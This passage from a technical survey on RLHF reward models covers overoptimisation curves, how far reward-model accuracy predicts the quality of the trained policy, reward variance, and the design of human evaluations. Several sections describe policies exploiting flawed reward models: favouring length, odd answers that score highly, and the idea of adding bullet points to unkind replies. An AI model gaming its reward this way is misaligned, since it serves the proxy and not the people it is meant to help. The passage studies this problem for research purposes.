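They traced the differences to the base models' own word probabilities. If one base model gives a word a 2% probability as an answer and the other gives it 1%, the logarithms of these probabilities differ by 0.69. Treated as a reward, that difference amounts to a two-to-one preference for the word. Scores calculated this way from the base models alone showed the same pattern of biases as the finished reward models.

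Two developers who start from different base models could therefore collect the same comparisons from the same labellers and still train their policies towards different values. Held-out accuracy might not reveal this, because the comparisons may contain little information about the questions on which the base models differ. Scoring a whole vocabulary is quick, requires no true reward and can expose preferences that nobody thought to test. However, a policy writes whole answers, and a reward model's preference for certain single words may not affect how it scores a paragraph.

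## Training against the reward model: how far fit predicts the outcome

Overoptimisation sets in gradually. Early in training, a higher score usually means better behaviour, but later the quality levels off and may fall while the score keeps rising. Stiennon and colleagues saw such a fall when people judged summaries. Tracing it in detail would take many human comparisons, so most research uses a cheaper substitute for human judges.

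### The rise and fall of the gold score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold reward model. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They fitted smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90% of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked the gold score throughout.

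Their measure of distance is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point:

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

They take the root because KL divergence grows like a squared distance. With the starting policy's average score set to zero, the gold score followed one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

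The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. The second formula cannot hold very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

For best-of-n sampling, the slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which is zero at the peak, so the peak lies at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The gain is back to zero at twice that distance. (One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so the peak lies at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and its height is $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The gain is back to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

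Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling. These are made-up values, but they show the shape of the curve.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Sixteen answers already give 90% of the best possible gain. Going from 147 answers to 60,000 takes about 400 times as much computation and loses a third of that gain. For reinforcement learning, with an $\alpha$ of 0.75 and a $\beta$ of 0.3, the gain would peak at 1.34, at a distance of 4.5 (a KL divergence of about 20). In the experiments too, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling before its gold score peaked, and its peak was higher. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how hard different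 methods have optimised.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula based on results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores held up better under optimisation. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the reward models did little better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. Gao and colleagues found only weak evidence for their expectation that two reward models with the same held-out loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size or amount of data, as they would if fit were all that mattered.

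They also explain why the gold score should fall at all. Suppose the reward model's score is the gold score plus independent random noise, with both normally distributed. Choosing high scores then partly selects lucky noise, and the share of any rise in score that is real equals

$$\frac{\text{variance of gold score}}{\text{variance of gold score} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

If the two variances are equal, the gold score rises by 1 when the reward model's score rises by 2. The gold score never falls in this case, so a fall must have some other cause. The researchers think the main one is that optimisation reaches answers unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

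One question from the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, its top answer was about a tornado. The small model gave the sponge 0.23 and the tornado 0.90, while the gold model gave them 0.48 and −0.34. Out of 30,000, the small model's top answer was about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model also makes mistakes, so the curves show how far a policy drifts from what the gold model scores highly, which may differ from what a person would prefer. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

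### What later work changed

Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also overoptimise. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but the best-of-n formula, a quadratic curve in $d$, fitted about equally well. The results so far support a rise and fall in win rate more firmly than they support either exact formula. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

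The original experiments did not establish how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues predicted from theory that it grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. To test this, they fitted reward models to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model of 70 billion parameters, and found the best gold score that each could reach by choosing among up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest reward model, their formula explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57% for a straight line. The plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%. If the gain is proportional to the square root of the logarithm, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 40%.

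The theory also suggests that the KL budget, which limits how far to optimise, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a dataset ten times as large justifies about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from an unchanged policy, so nobody has yet confirmed this rule by training a policy.

Gao and colleagues also estimate that dividing the same total distance into $k$ rounds of training, and refitting the reward model for each round, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. In the reinforcement learning example above, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.34 to about 3.2. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that distances simply add up. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption.

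### How well accuracy predicts the gain

A developer choosing between reward models usually knows their accuracy but not their $\alpha$ and $\beta$. To test how well accuracy predicts the outcome of optimisation, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, fitted ten reward models to the same public comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as imperfect copies of it, giving 90 pairings. The researchers optimised the same starting policy against each reward model, once by best-of-n sampling with 1,280 answers and once by PPO without a KL penalty.

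The quantity they wanted to predict is *policy regret*, the gold reward a policy loses because it optimised the wrong function. If $J(\pi)$ is the policy's average gold reward, then

$$\text{policy regret} = \frac{\max J - J(\pi)}{\max J - \min J}$$

where the maximum and minimum range over all policies within the same KL budget. The best such policy has a regret of 0 and the worst a regret of 1. Nobody can search through every policy within a budget, so Wen and colleagues substitute the *normalised drop ratio*:

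$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{copy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi_{\text{copy}}$ is the policy optimised against the imperfect reward model, and $\pi_{\text{gold}}$ is the policy optimised against the gold model with the same settings. If the gold reward starts at 2 and reaches 6 after training on the gold model but 5 after training on the imperfect one, the ratio is $(5-2)/(6-2) = 3/4$. Despite the name, higher is better, and a negative ratio means that optimisation left the policy worse than it started.

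Accuracy predicted the ratio moderately well. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, but reward models of similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. The PPO figure is also unstable. When the researchers tested the same reward models again without a KL penalty, they got 0.48. With a moderate penalty they got 0.67, perhaps because the penalty keeps training closer to the answers on which they had measured accuracy. The 90 pairings come from only ten reward models, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent pairings would.

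The choice of test comparisons somewhat affected how well fit predicted the outcome. For best-of-n sampling, the most informative comparisons were between a middling answer and a poor one. For PPO, they were between an excellent answer and a middling one, presumably because PPO pushes the policy further and the reward model has to tell good answers apart. Taking the answers from the policy being optimised did not reliably improve the prediction.

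Measuring accuracy on the same subject as the outcome helped only with best-of-n sampling. Accuracy on mathematics questions correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results in mathematics, but at only 0.15 with PPO results. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO training.

Tests with more answers per prompt predicted the results slightly better. With five answers instead of two, the correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n sampling and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Five answers take more labelling, though, and when the researchers held the number of human judgements fixed, extra answers still helped with best-of-n sampling but gave no significant advantage with PPO. Thies and colleagues had left open how calibration error affects training. Here it predicted the results poorly, with a correlation of 0.17 for best-of-n sampling and 0.06 for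 PPO.

If random noise were a reward model's only fault, accuracy would determine the outcome exactly. Wen and colleagues derive the relationship between accuracy and the real share of any gain and solve it numerically, but it simplifies to

$$\text{real share} = \sin^2\!\big(180^\circ \times (\text{accuracy} - 0.5)\big)$$

At 67% accuracy, a quarter of the gain would be real, rising to half at 75% and three quarters at 83%. The measured results did not all follow this curve. Gold scores hardly fell with more sampling when the gold model was fitted to unflipped labels, but they fell for nearly every copy when it was fitted with 15% of labels flipped. Reward models with the same accuracy can therefore differ in how soon they fail, and noise alone does not explain the difference.

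Flipped labels are an artificial kind of error. In a smaller check, the researchers fitted reward models to different portions of the training data. Accuracy predicted the best-of-n results less well for these models than for models that differed in size and type. The researchers also tried published reward models, using GPT-4o to judge the answers the models chose. More accurate models again tended to do better, with many exceptions.

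### Best-of-n sampling and PPO on RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues used ordinary skill tests instead of a gold model. In the best-of-16 experiment mentioned earlier, they counted how many of the chosen answers to questions in mathematics, programming, factual recall and other subjects were good. Across 113 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with these results, so they accounted for about three quarters of the variation. Skill in spotting factual errors was the best single predictor. Scores on the benchmark's mathematics questions predicted results in mathematics and programming especially well.

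PPO gave different results. The researchers used it to train one starting policy, a version of the Tulu 3 language model, against 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, while a model trained directly on the same preference data scored 60.3. Poor reward models gave poor results, but every suitable reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark brought the policy to roughly the same level as the directly trained model.

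The reported results come from the best checkpoint of each policy across a range of training settings, which may have made the reward models look more alike. Overoptimisation appears late in training, so this choice hides it. Policies trained against two reward models could reach the same peak performance even if further training against one of them soon ruined the policy. A careful developer would also stop at the peak, but would need an independent test to find it.

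Performance also dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy. Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3 share the same base model and differ only in their later training, yet reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, including some of the highest scorers on the benchmark, worked badly for training the Tulu policy. Lowering the KL penalty did not remove the problem. Reward models whose training prompts differed from those used in PPO did worse too. Malik and colleagues advise developers to repeat the recipe behind a successful reward model on their own base model instead of downloading the finished one.

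### Accurate scores that barely differ

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between them. If the gaps are tiny, the policy has little to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, make this precise with *reward variance*, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's own answers to a prompt:

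$$\text{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two answers drawn independently from the policy. Answers that the policy rarely generates contribute little, even if the reward model scores them very differently.

Consider a policy that gives three answers equally often, and two reward models for training it.

| | True reward | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
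|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Fair answer | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Bad answer | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | | 100% | 67% |
| Reward variance | | 0.00007 | 0.17 |

In the simplest version of policy-gradient training, each answer has an adjustable number that sets its probability. Training raises that number at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. At the start, the true reward rises at a rate of 0.002 under the accurate model and 0.056 under the less accurate one, 25 times as fast. The less accurate model wrongly scores the bad answer above the fair one, but it pushes the policy strongly towards the good answer. Training with either model would eventually make the policy give only the good answer, but the time this takes differs, and real training runs stop after a limited time.

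Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. The second proof assumes, as in the example, that each whole answer has its own adjustable number, which is not true of real language models. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. In some cases a policy did better when trained on an imperfect reward model with high variance than on the true reward.

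The example depends on the choice of units. Multiplying the accurate model's scores by 50 changes them to 1, 0.5 and 0, which gives them the same variance as the other model's scores. The true reward then rises at a rate of 0.111, twice as fast as under the less accurate model. Razin and colleagues accept that scale alone is uninteresting, and they normalised rewards in their experiments so that variance would reflect how well a model separates answers.

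A single scale factor, however, cannot fix every case of slow learning. Suppose an accurate model scores the three answers 1, 0.98 and 0, and the policy almost never gives the third. The scores are already well spread, so normalising across all three changes little, and the two answers the policy usually gives still differ by only 0.02. Some algorithms, including GRPO, rescale the scores within each batch of answers to the same prompt, which would widen that gap. But they would widen it just as much if it came from noise in the reward model, so rescaling solves slow learning only when the small differences are correct.

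Because the variance of a reward model's scores depends on the policy, the model can give clearly different scores to one policy's answers but similar scores to another's. This may partly explain why reward models from a different lineage worked so poorly for training the Tulu policy, though mistaken scores could have the same effect.

### Higher accuracy with worse results

In some experiments, the most accurate reward models produced worse policies than less accurate ones. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 language models to write long answers to factual questions. They used PPO with reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, which they had trained for varying numbers of steps. The factuality models, for example, ranged in accuracy from 64% to 77%. For all three qualities, moderately accurate reward models produced the best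 policies.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models were overfitted and that moderately accurate ones gave more varied rewards, which encouraged the policy to explore. Their measurements only partly support the explanation about varied rewards. The most successful reward model gave more varied rewards than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less varied rewards for factuality.

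The result is weak evidence of a paradox. Three other reward models, with accuracies of 70%, 78% and 71%, scored the finished policies. They were barely more accurate than the best of the reward models under test, so a policy trained on a very accurate reward model could have scored lower because of their mistakes. Selection may also have contributed. When researchers compare many reward models using noisy measurements, the best result will often come from the middle of the accuracy range because more of the candidates are there.

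*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer contrast. It compared two *generative reward models*, language models that write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. The accuracies of the two models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. The researchers then used each model to train a copy of the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, programming and instruction following, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

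Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the reasons behind a reward model's choices. In one example, a person says that a presentation went terribly. A reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but gives the sympathetic reply's bullet points as the reason. A policy trained on such judgements could earn reward by adding bullet points to unkind answers. The researchers use *spurious correctness* to mean the share of correct choices that rest on the wrong reasons. A stricter measure, the *fidelity score*, is the share of all choices that are correct and rest on the right reasons.

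| HelpSteer3 benchmark | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Spurious correctness | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Fidelity score | 44.5% | 30.6% |

Researchers report that fidelity predicts RLHF results better than accuracy does. They also trained reward models by rewarding them only when both the choice and the reasons were right. For a 14-billion-parameter model, this raised fidelity on HelpSteer3 to 54.0%, compared with 40.1% when training rewarded the choice alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 76.3% and 75.5%. Policies trained with the new reward models improved consistently.

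The language model Gemini-3-Pro wrote most of the reference reasons and checked every explanation against them. The researchers validated this measure against human annotators, but it still partly reflects how closely a reward model's reasoning matches Gemini's. The two reward models in the first comparison also differ in size and training, so reasons may not be the only cause of the collapse. In addition, a written explanation may not describe what produced a choice. The improvement from training on reasons is better evidence, because the researchers compared reward models built on the same base model.

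### What each experiment varied

These results conflict less than they first appear to, because the reward models differed in different ways and the researchers measured success differently.

| Source | What differed between reward models | What measured success |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Size and amount of data | Gold reward model |
| Wen and colleagues | Share of flipped labels | Gold reward models |
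| Malik and colleagues | Base model, data and training settings | Skill benchmarks |
| Razin and colleagues | Separation between scores | Ground-truth reward |
| Chen and colleagues | Number of training steps | Other reward models |
| Lai and colleagues | Quality of reasons | Skill benchmarks |

Flipping labels lowers a reward model's accuracy along with most other properties that make it useful, so accuracy predicts the outcome fairly well. Accuracy is also a fairly good predictor when a collection runs from very poor reward models to very good ones. Reward models that are all reasonably accurate still differ in ways that are harder to see in held-out comparisons, including how well a model suits the policy, whether its scores separate the policy's usual answers, and whether training will lead the policy to answers that the model scores wrongly.

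How well a reward model's accuracy predicts the outcome also depends on the optimisation method. Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model to rank answers from an unchanged policy, which is close to what accuracy measures. PPO also responds to the size of the gaps between scores, and it moves the policy towards answers that no test included. Accuracy predicted results less well for PPO than for best-of-n sampling, whether success was measured with a gold model or with benchmarks.

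A developer can therefore use accuracy to reject bad reward models, but should choose among good ones by running short training trials with the policy they intend to use. The evidence that a closer fit gives people a better policy is less direct. Unlike Preference Proxy Evaluations, none of these experiments had people compare the trained policies. The levelling-off that Malik and colleagues found may be partly due to their tests. A better reward model could make a policy's answers clearer or more considerate without raising its mathematics scores, and those scores could also stay level while the answers became longer and more flattering.

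## Having people judge the trained policies

To find out whether a reward model that fits people's comparisons more closely leads to a better policy for them, researchers have to show people answers from the trained policies and ask which they prefer. This requires training a policy with each reward model and then collecting hundreds or thousands of judgements.

### Setting up the comparison

Researchers train copies of one policy against different reward models and keep everything else the same. They can then compare the copies at the same KL distance. Using the same $\beta$ for every copy doesn't ensure this, because reward models score on different scales and one policy may move much further than another. Researchers can also save each policy at several points in training and have people judge every version to see whether quality has started to fall.

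The untrained starting policy belongs in the comparison too. People may clearly prefer one trained policy to another even when both are worse than the starting policy.

The judges should be people who did not label the training data, and they need to be stakeholders if the results are to support a claim about stakeholders. A reward model fitted to certain labellers' choices also picks up their particular tastes, such as a liking for bullet points, so a policy trained on it will please those labellers more than it pleases others. Using new judges from the same agency removes the effect of individual labellers' tastes, but not of tastes shared across the agency's pool.

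Each judge sees a prompt that was not used in training and two answers in random order, without knowing which policy wrote which. The order is random because some judges favour the answer in a particular position. If a judge with no real preference picks the left answer 60% of the time, always putting the trained policy's answer on the left would give that policy an undeserved advantage. With random order, the habit only adds noise. Judges should also be able to call a tie, and the researchers should decide in advance how to count ties.

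Finally, researchers should train several policies on each reward model with different random seeds, because two runs with identical settings can turn out differently.

### How many judgements it takes

Suppose researchers want to be able to detect a win rate of 55%, where 50% would mean that the two policies are equally good. They accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference that does not exist, and they want an 80% chance (the *power* of the test) of finding a real one. The number of judgements they need is

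$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}\big)^2}{(0.55 - 0.50)^2} \approx 780$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small differences are expensive to detect. A win rate of 60% takes about 190 judgements and one of 52% about 4,900.

Allowing ties can reduce the number of judgements the test needs. Suppose judges prefer the trained policy on 35% of prompts, prefer the starting policy on 25% and have no preference on the other 40%. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate is 55%. Forcing the judges to choose would also give about 55%, since they would split the 40% at random, but those random choices would add noise. The test needs about 470 judgements if ties are allowed, compared with 780 if they aren't.

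The formula assumes that judgements are independent, which is untrue if several people judge the same pair of answers. When one answer contains an obvious mistake, most of them will reject it. If each prompt gets $m$ judgements, and any two judgements of the same prompt have a correlation of $\rho$, researchers must multiply the total by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With ten judgements per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9 and the total rises to about 1,490.

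| Judgements per prompt | Prompts needed | Total judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 780 | 780 |
| 2 | 430 | 860 |
| 5 | 220 | 1,100 |
| 10 | 149 | 1,490 |
| 50 | 92 | 4,600 |

At this correlation, the study needs at least about 78 prompts, however many people judge each one. The same calculation applies to judges, because one person's judgments of 50 pairs all reflect the same tastes.

More judgements do not reduce the variation between training runs either. Suppose win rates have a standard deviation of three percentage points across runs. With 780 judgements of a single run, the total standard error is about 3.5 points, and with 10,000 judgements it is still 3.0. Spreading the 780 judgements over five runs reduces it to 2.2.

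Testing many reward models takes even more judgements. If researchers compare nine trained policies with the starting policy and allow each comparison a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is far above 5%. Dividing the 5% among the nine comparisons keeps the overall chance at or below 5%, but each comparison then needs about 1,300 judgements.

### Early human evaluations

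The first large evaluations of language models tested whether RLHF worked at all, rather than which reward model worked best. Stiennon and colleagues had people compare each policy's summaries of Reddit posts with the summaries the posters had written. People preferred the summaries of an RLHF policy with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time. They preferred those of a policy ten times as large, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, 43% of the time.

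Some of the improvement came from the RLHF policies learning to write longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered their results by about five points, though people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter policy about 65% of the time. When labellers rated summaries from 1 to 7, they gave a 7 to 45% of this policy's summaries, compared with 20% for an imitation-only policy of the same size and 23% for the human-written ones.

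In another experiment, Stiennon and colleagues varied how hard they optimised policies against an earlier version of their reward model. People liked the summaries better than before after light optimisation, but their preference fell with further optimisation, even though the reward model predicted it would keep rising. Human judgments therefore followed the same pattern as the gold-score curves. Judging a policy only at the end of training can mislead, because a reward model might look useless after heavy optimisation even though it would have helped if training had stopped earlier.

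The labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. The researchers had used their own judgement to define a good summary and trained the labellers to match it. The high agreement confirms that the labellers applied the researchers' standard, but Reddit users may have a different one.

OpenAI tested whether its InstructGPT policies pleased only the people whose choices had shaped them. It hired a second group of labellers who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the original group. OpenAI also split its training labellers into five groups and fitted reward models to four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the groups they had been fitted to with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. The policy had evidently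 learned more than the quirks of a few individuals. But the new labellers came from the same agencies as the original ones, so these results provide little evidence about people outside such a pool.

### Better and worse reward models under PPO

In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) varied the reward model. They used PPO to train copies of Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, against four published reward models of about 7 billion parameters each, with the same settings every time. Three postgraduates then compared the policies' answers with the answers marked as preferred in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 made the same comparisons.

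| Reward model | Accuracy | People: win / tie / loss | GPT-4: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | 51 / 24 / 25% | 56 / 11 / 33% |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | 58 / 20 / 22% | 62 / 8 / 30% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0% | 80 / 12 / 8% | 78 / 0 / 22% |
| Starling-7B | 78.2% | 80 / 18 / 2% | 79 / 5 / 16% |

More accurate reward models produced policies that people liked at least as well, but the gains in wins were not proportional to the gains in accuracy. Accuracy rises by 24 points from Beaver to Ziya while the share of wins rises by 7, and from Ziya to Pythia accuracy rises by 2 points while the share of wins rises by 22. Liu and colleagues do not state how many answers the postgraduates judged, so readers cannot calculate how much of this unevenness is noise.

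Beaver's accuracy was below 50% overall and only 25% on helpfulness pairs, yet the policy trained on it beat the dataset's answers twice as often as it lost to them. Alpaca-7B may already have written better answers than the dataset's before PPO training. Since nobody judged its answers from before training, the experiment ranks the four reward models but cannot show that training on any of them helped.

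The accuracy figures also depend on GPT-4. Liu and colleagues had it relabel the dataset to remove errors, and its labels differed from the originals on 1,376 of the 4,851 pairs they kept in the mixed test set. A reward model could therefore score well partly by matching GPT-4's preferences. The postgraduates' judgments avoid this problem, although the postgraduates were told to put harmlessness first, much as GPT-4 was when it judged the policies.

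The policies' training scores were misleading. The policy trained on Beaver earned the highest average reward, and the one trained on Starling earned the lowest. But each reward model has its own scale, so a developer cannot choose between two of them by comparing how high their training curves climb.

### Nine reward models on Chatbot Arena

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of whether fit predicts people's verdicts in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which introduced the Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark. They chose nine popular reward models that scored well on RewardBench, expecting these to be the hardest to tell apart. The starting policy was always Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

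The starting policy wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and all nine reward models scored the same 128,000 answers. For each prompt, the answer that a reward model scored highest became its preferred answer, and the answer at a randomly drawn rank became its rejected answer. The draw was the same for all nine reward models. Each reward model produced its own set of 8,000 comparisons.

Frick and colleagues then trained one copy of the policy on each set by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly on the comparisons. Its loss for each pair is

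$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\Big)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. This is the usual reward-model loss with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ in place of the reward. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely, relative to the starting policy, than the rejected one.

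Chatbot Arena hosted the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes. Users typed their own prompts, saw two answers and voted before learning which models had produced them. The people who asked the questions therefore also judged the answers, though visitors to such a site may not resemble other chatbot users.

Frick and colleagues turned the votes into Arena Scores with the Bradley-Terry model. The scores use the same scale as chess ratings, so the expected win rate for a lead of $d$ points is

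$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

The table gives each policy's score with its 95% interval, the win rate the score implies against the untrained policy, and the reward model's accuracy and rank correlation on an earlier set of 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes. Accuracy leaves out ties. The rank correlation measures how closely the reward model's overall ranking of the 20 language models in that set matches the voters' ranking.

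| Reward model | Arena Score | Implied win rate | Accuracy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 (1206–1226) | 55.4% | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 (1199–1219) | 54.4% | 64.6% | 0.91 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 (1194–1212) | 53.7% | 62.1% | 0.76 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 1200 (1191–1209) | 53.2% | 59.1% | 0.69 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 1189 (1181–1198) | 51.6% | 60.6% | 0.89 |
| *Untrained policy* | 1178 (1168–1187) | | | |
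| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 (1166–1185) | 49.7% | 62.4% | 0.88 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 (1163–1182) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 0.95 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 (1163–1182) | 49.3% | 61.0% | 0.76 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1172 (1163–1180) | 49.1% | 59.3% | 0.86 |

Four policies clearly beat the untrained one. A fifth scored higher, but its interval overlaps with the untrained policy's. The remaining four scored slightly lower than the untrained policy, and their intervals overlap almost completely with its interval, so training them had no detectable benefit. All nine reward models had done well on an established benchmark, but a developer who picked one at random would have had only slightly better than an even chance of improving the policy.

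Even the best reward model produced only a modest benefit. Users would prefer the trained policy's answer to the untrained policy's 55% of the time. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored 1228, would beat the untrained policy 57% of the time.

A reward model's size did not reliably predict its success. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, had the lowest-scoring policy, and InternLM2's smaller reward model did better than its larger one. Sharing a base model with the policy did not ensure success either, as the result for Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B shows.

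People compared each pair of models about 190 times on average, which alone gives a standard error of 3.6 points on the win rate. The Bradley-Terry model reduces this error by also using indirect evidence, such as how each of the two did against a third model. But the intervals cover only uncertainty from the votes. Frick and colleagues trained one policy per reward model, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the scores would change if they repeated the training.

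### Which measures predicted the votes

Frick and colleagues report that accuracy on human votes predicted the Arena Scores better than anything else they measured, with a correlation of 0.77. The overall accuracies in the table give a slightly lower correlation, 0.71. Either figure supports the claim that reward models that fit human votes more closely lead to policies people like better. But with only nine reward models, the estimate is imprecise, and the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95.

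The result also depends on the two Athene reward models, which had the highest accuracies and produced the best policies. Without them, the correlation in the table drops to 0.28. Four of the benchmark's authors had worked on Athene. Blind voting prevents that from influencing the votes. But the accuracy test and the final votes both came from Chatbot Arena, so a reward model suited to that site's users would do well on both. For a developer, this is a reason to measure accuracy on comparisons from the people who will use the policy, not a defect.

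Ranking whole language models correctly did not lead to a better policy. Skywork-Gemma-2-27B came closest to the voters' ranking of the 20 models, with a correlation of 0.95, but it had the lowest accuracy on single votes, and the policy trained with it did not improve. A reward model can make many mistakes on single answers and still rank the models well, because the mistakes average out over hundreds of comparisons. They do not average out in DPO, which learns from one comparison at a time.

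RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena Scores. But Frick and colleagues had picked reward models with high scores, so the differences between them were small. The correlation therefore does not mean that a higher score on RewardBench generally leads to a worse policy.

They also tested whether a reward model's weakest subjects matter most, on the theory that training will exploit any weakness. They converted accuracies on six categories of prompts, such as mathematics, coding and hard questions, to a common scale, then summarised each reward model by a low value among the six instead of the average. The correlation with the Arena Scores rose to as much as 0.80. The theory is plausible, but nine reward models are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.80 from one of 0.77.

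A crude rule that always picks the longer answer matched 59.7% of votes on hard prompts. Five reward models did worse, including three of the nine used for training: OffsetBias (59.4%), Nemotron (59.1%) and Skywork-Gemma (56.2%). OffsetBias and Nemotron are so close to the rule that the differences could be due to chance, but a reward model with billions of parameters ought to beat it easily.

The rule would be a poor reward to train on, however. When Frick and colleagues tested it on pairs of programs, one correct and one wrong, it picked the correct program only 31% of the time, compared with 74% for OffsetBias. The two had almost the same accuracy on hard prompts, and users clearly preferred the policy trained with OffsetBias to the untrained one. Accuracy on human votes alone would not have shown this difference, which is a reason to test reward models on correctness too.

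The experiment used only one starting policy, and Frick and colleagues warn that other training methods may require different things of a reward model. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers written by the starting policy, so it gives a reward model fewer chances to go wrong than PPO does. Malik and colleagues found the levelling-off under PPO on skill tests, and nobody has repeated the Chatbot Arena experiment with PPO-trained policies to see whether people's votes level off too.

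### When a model judge can stand in for people

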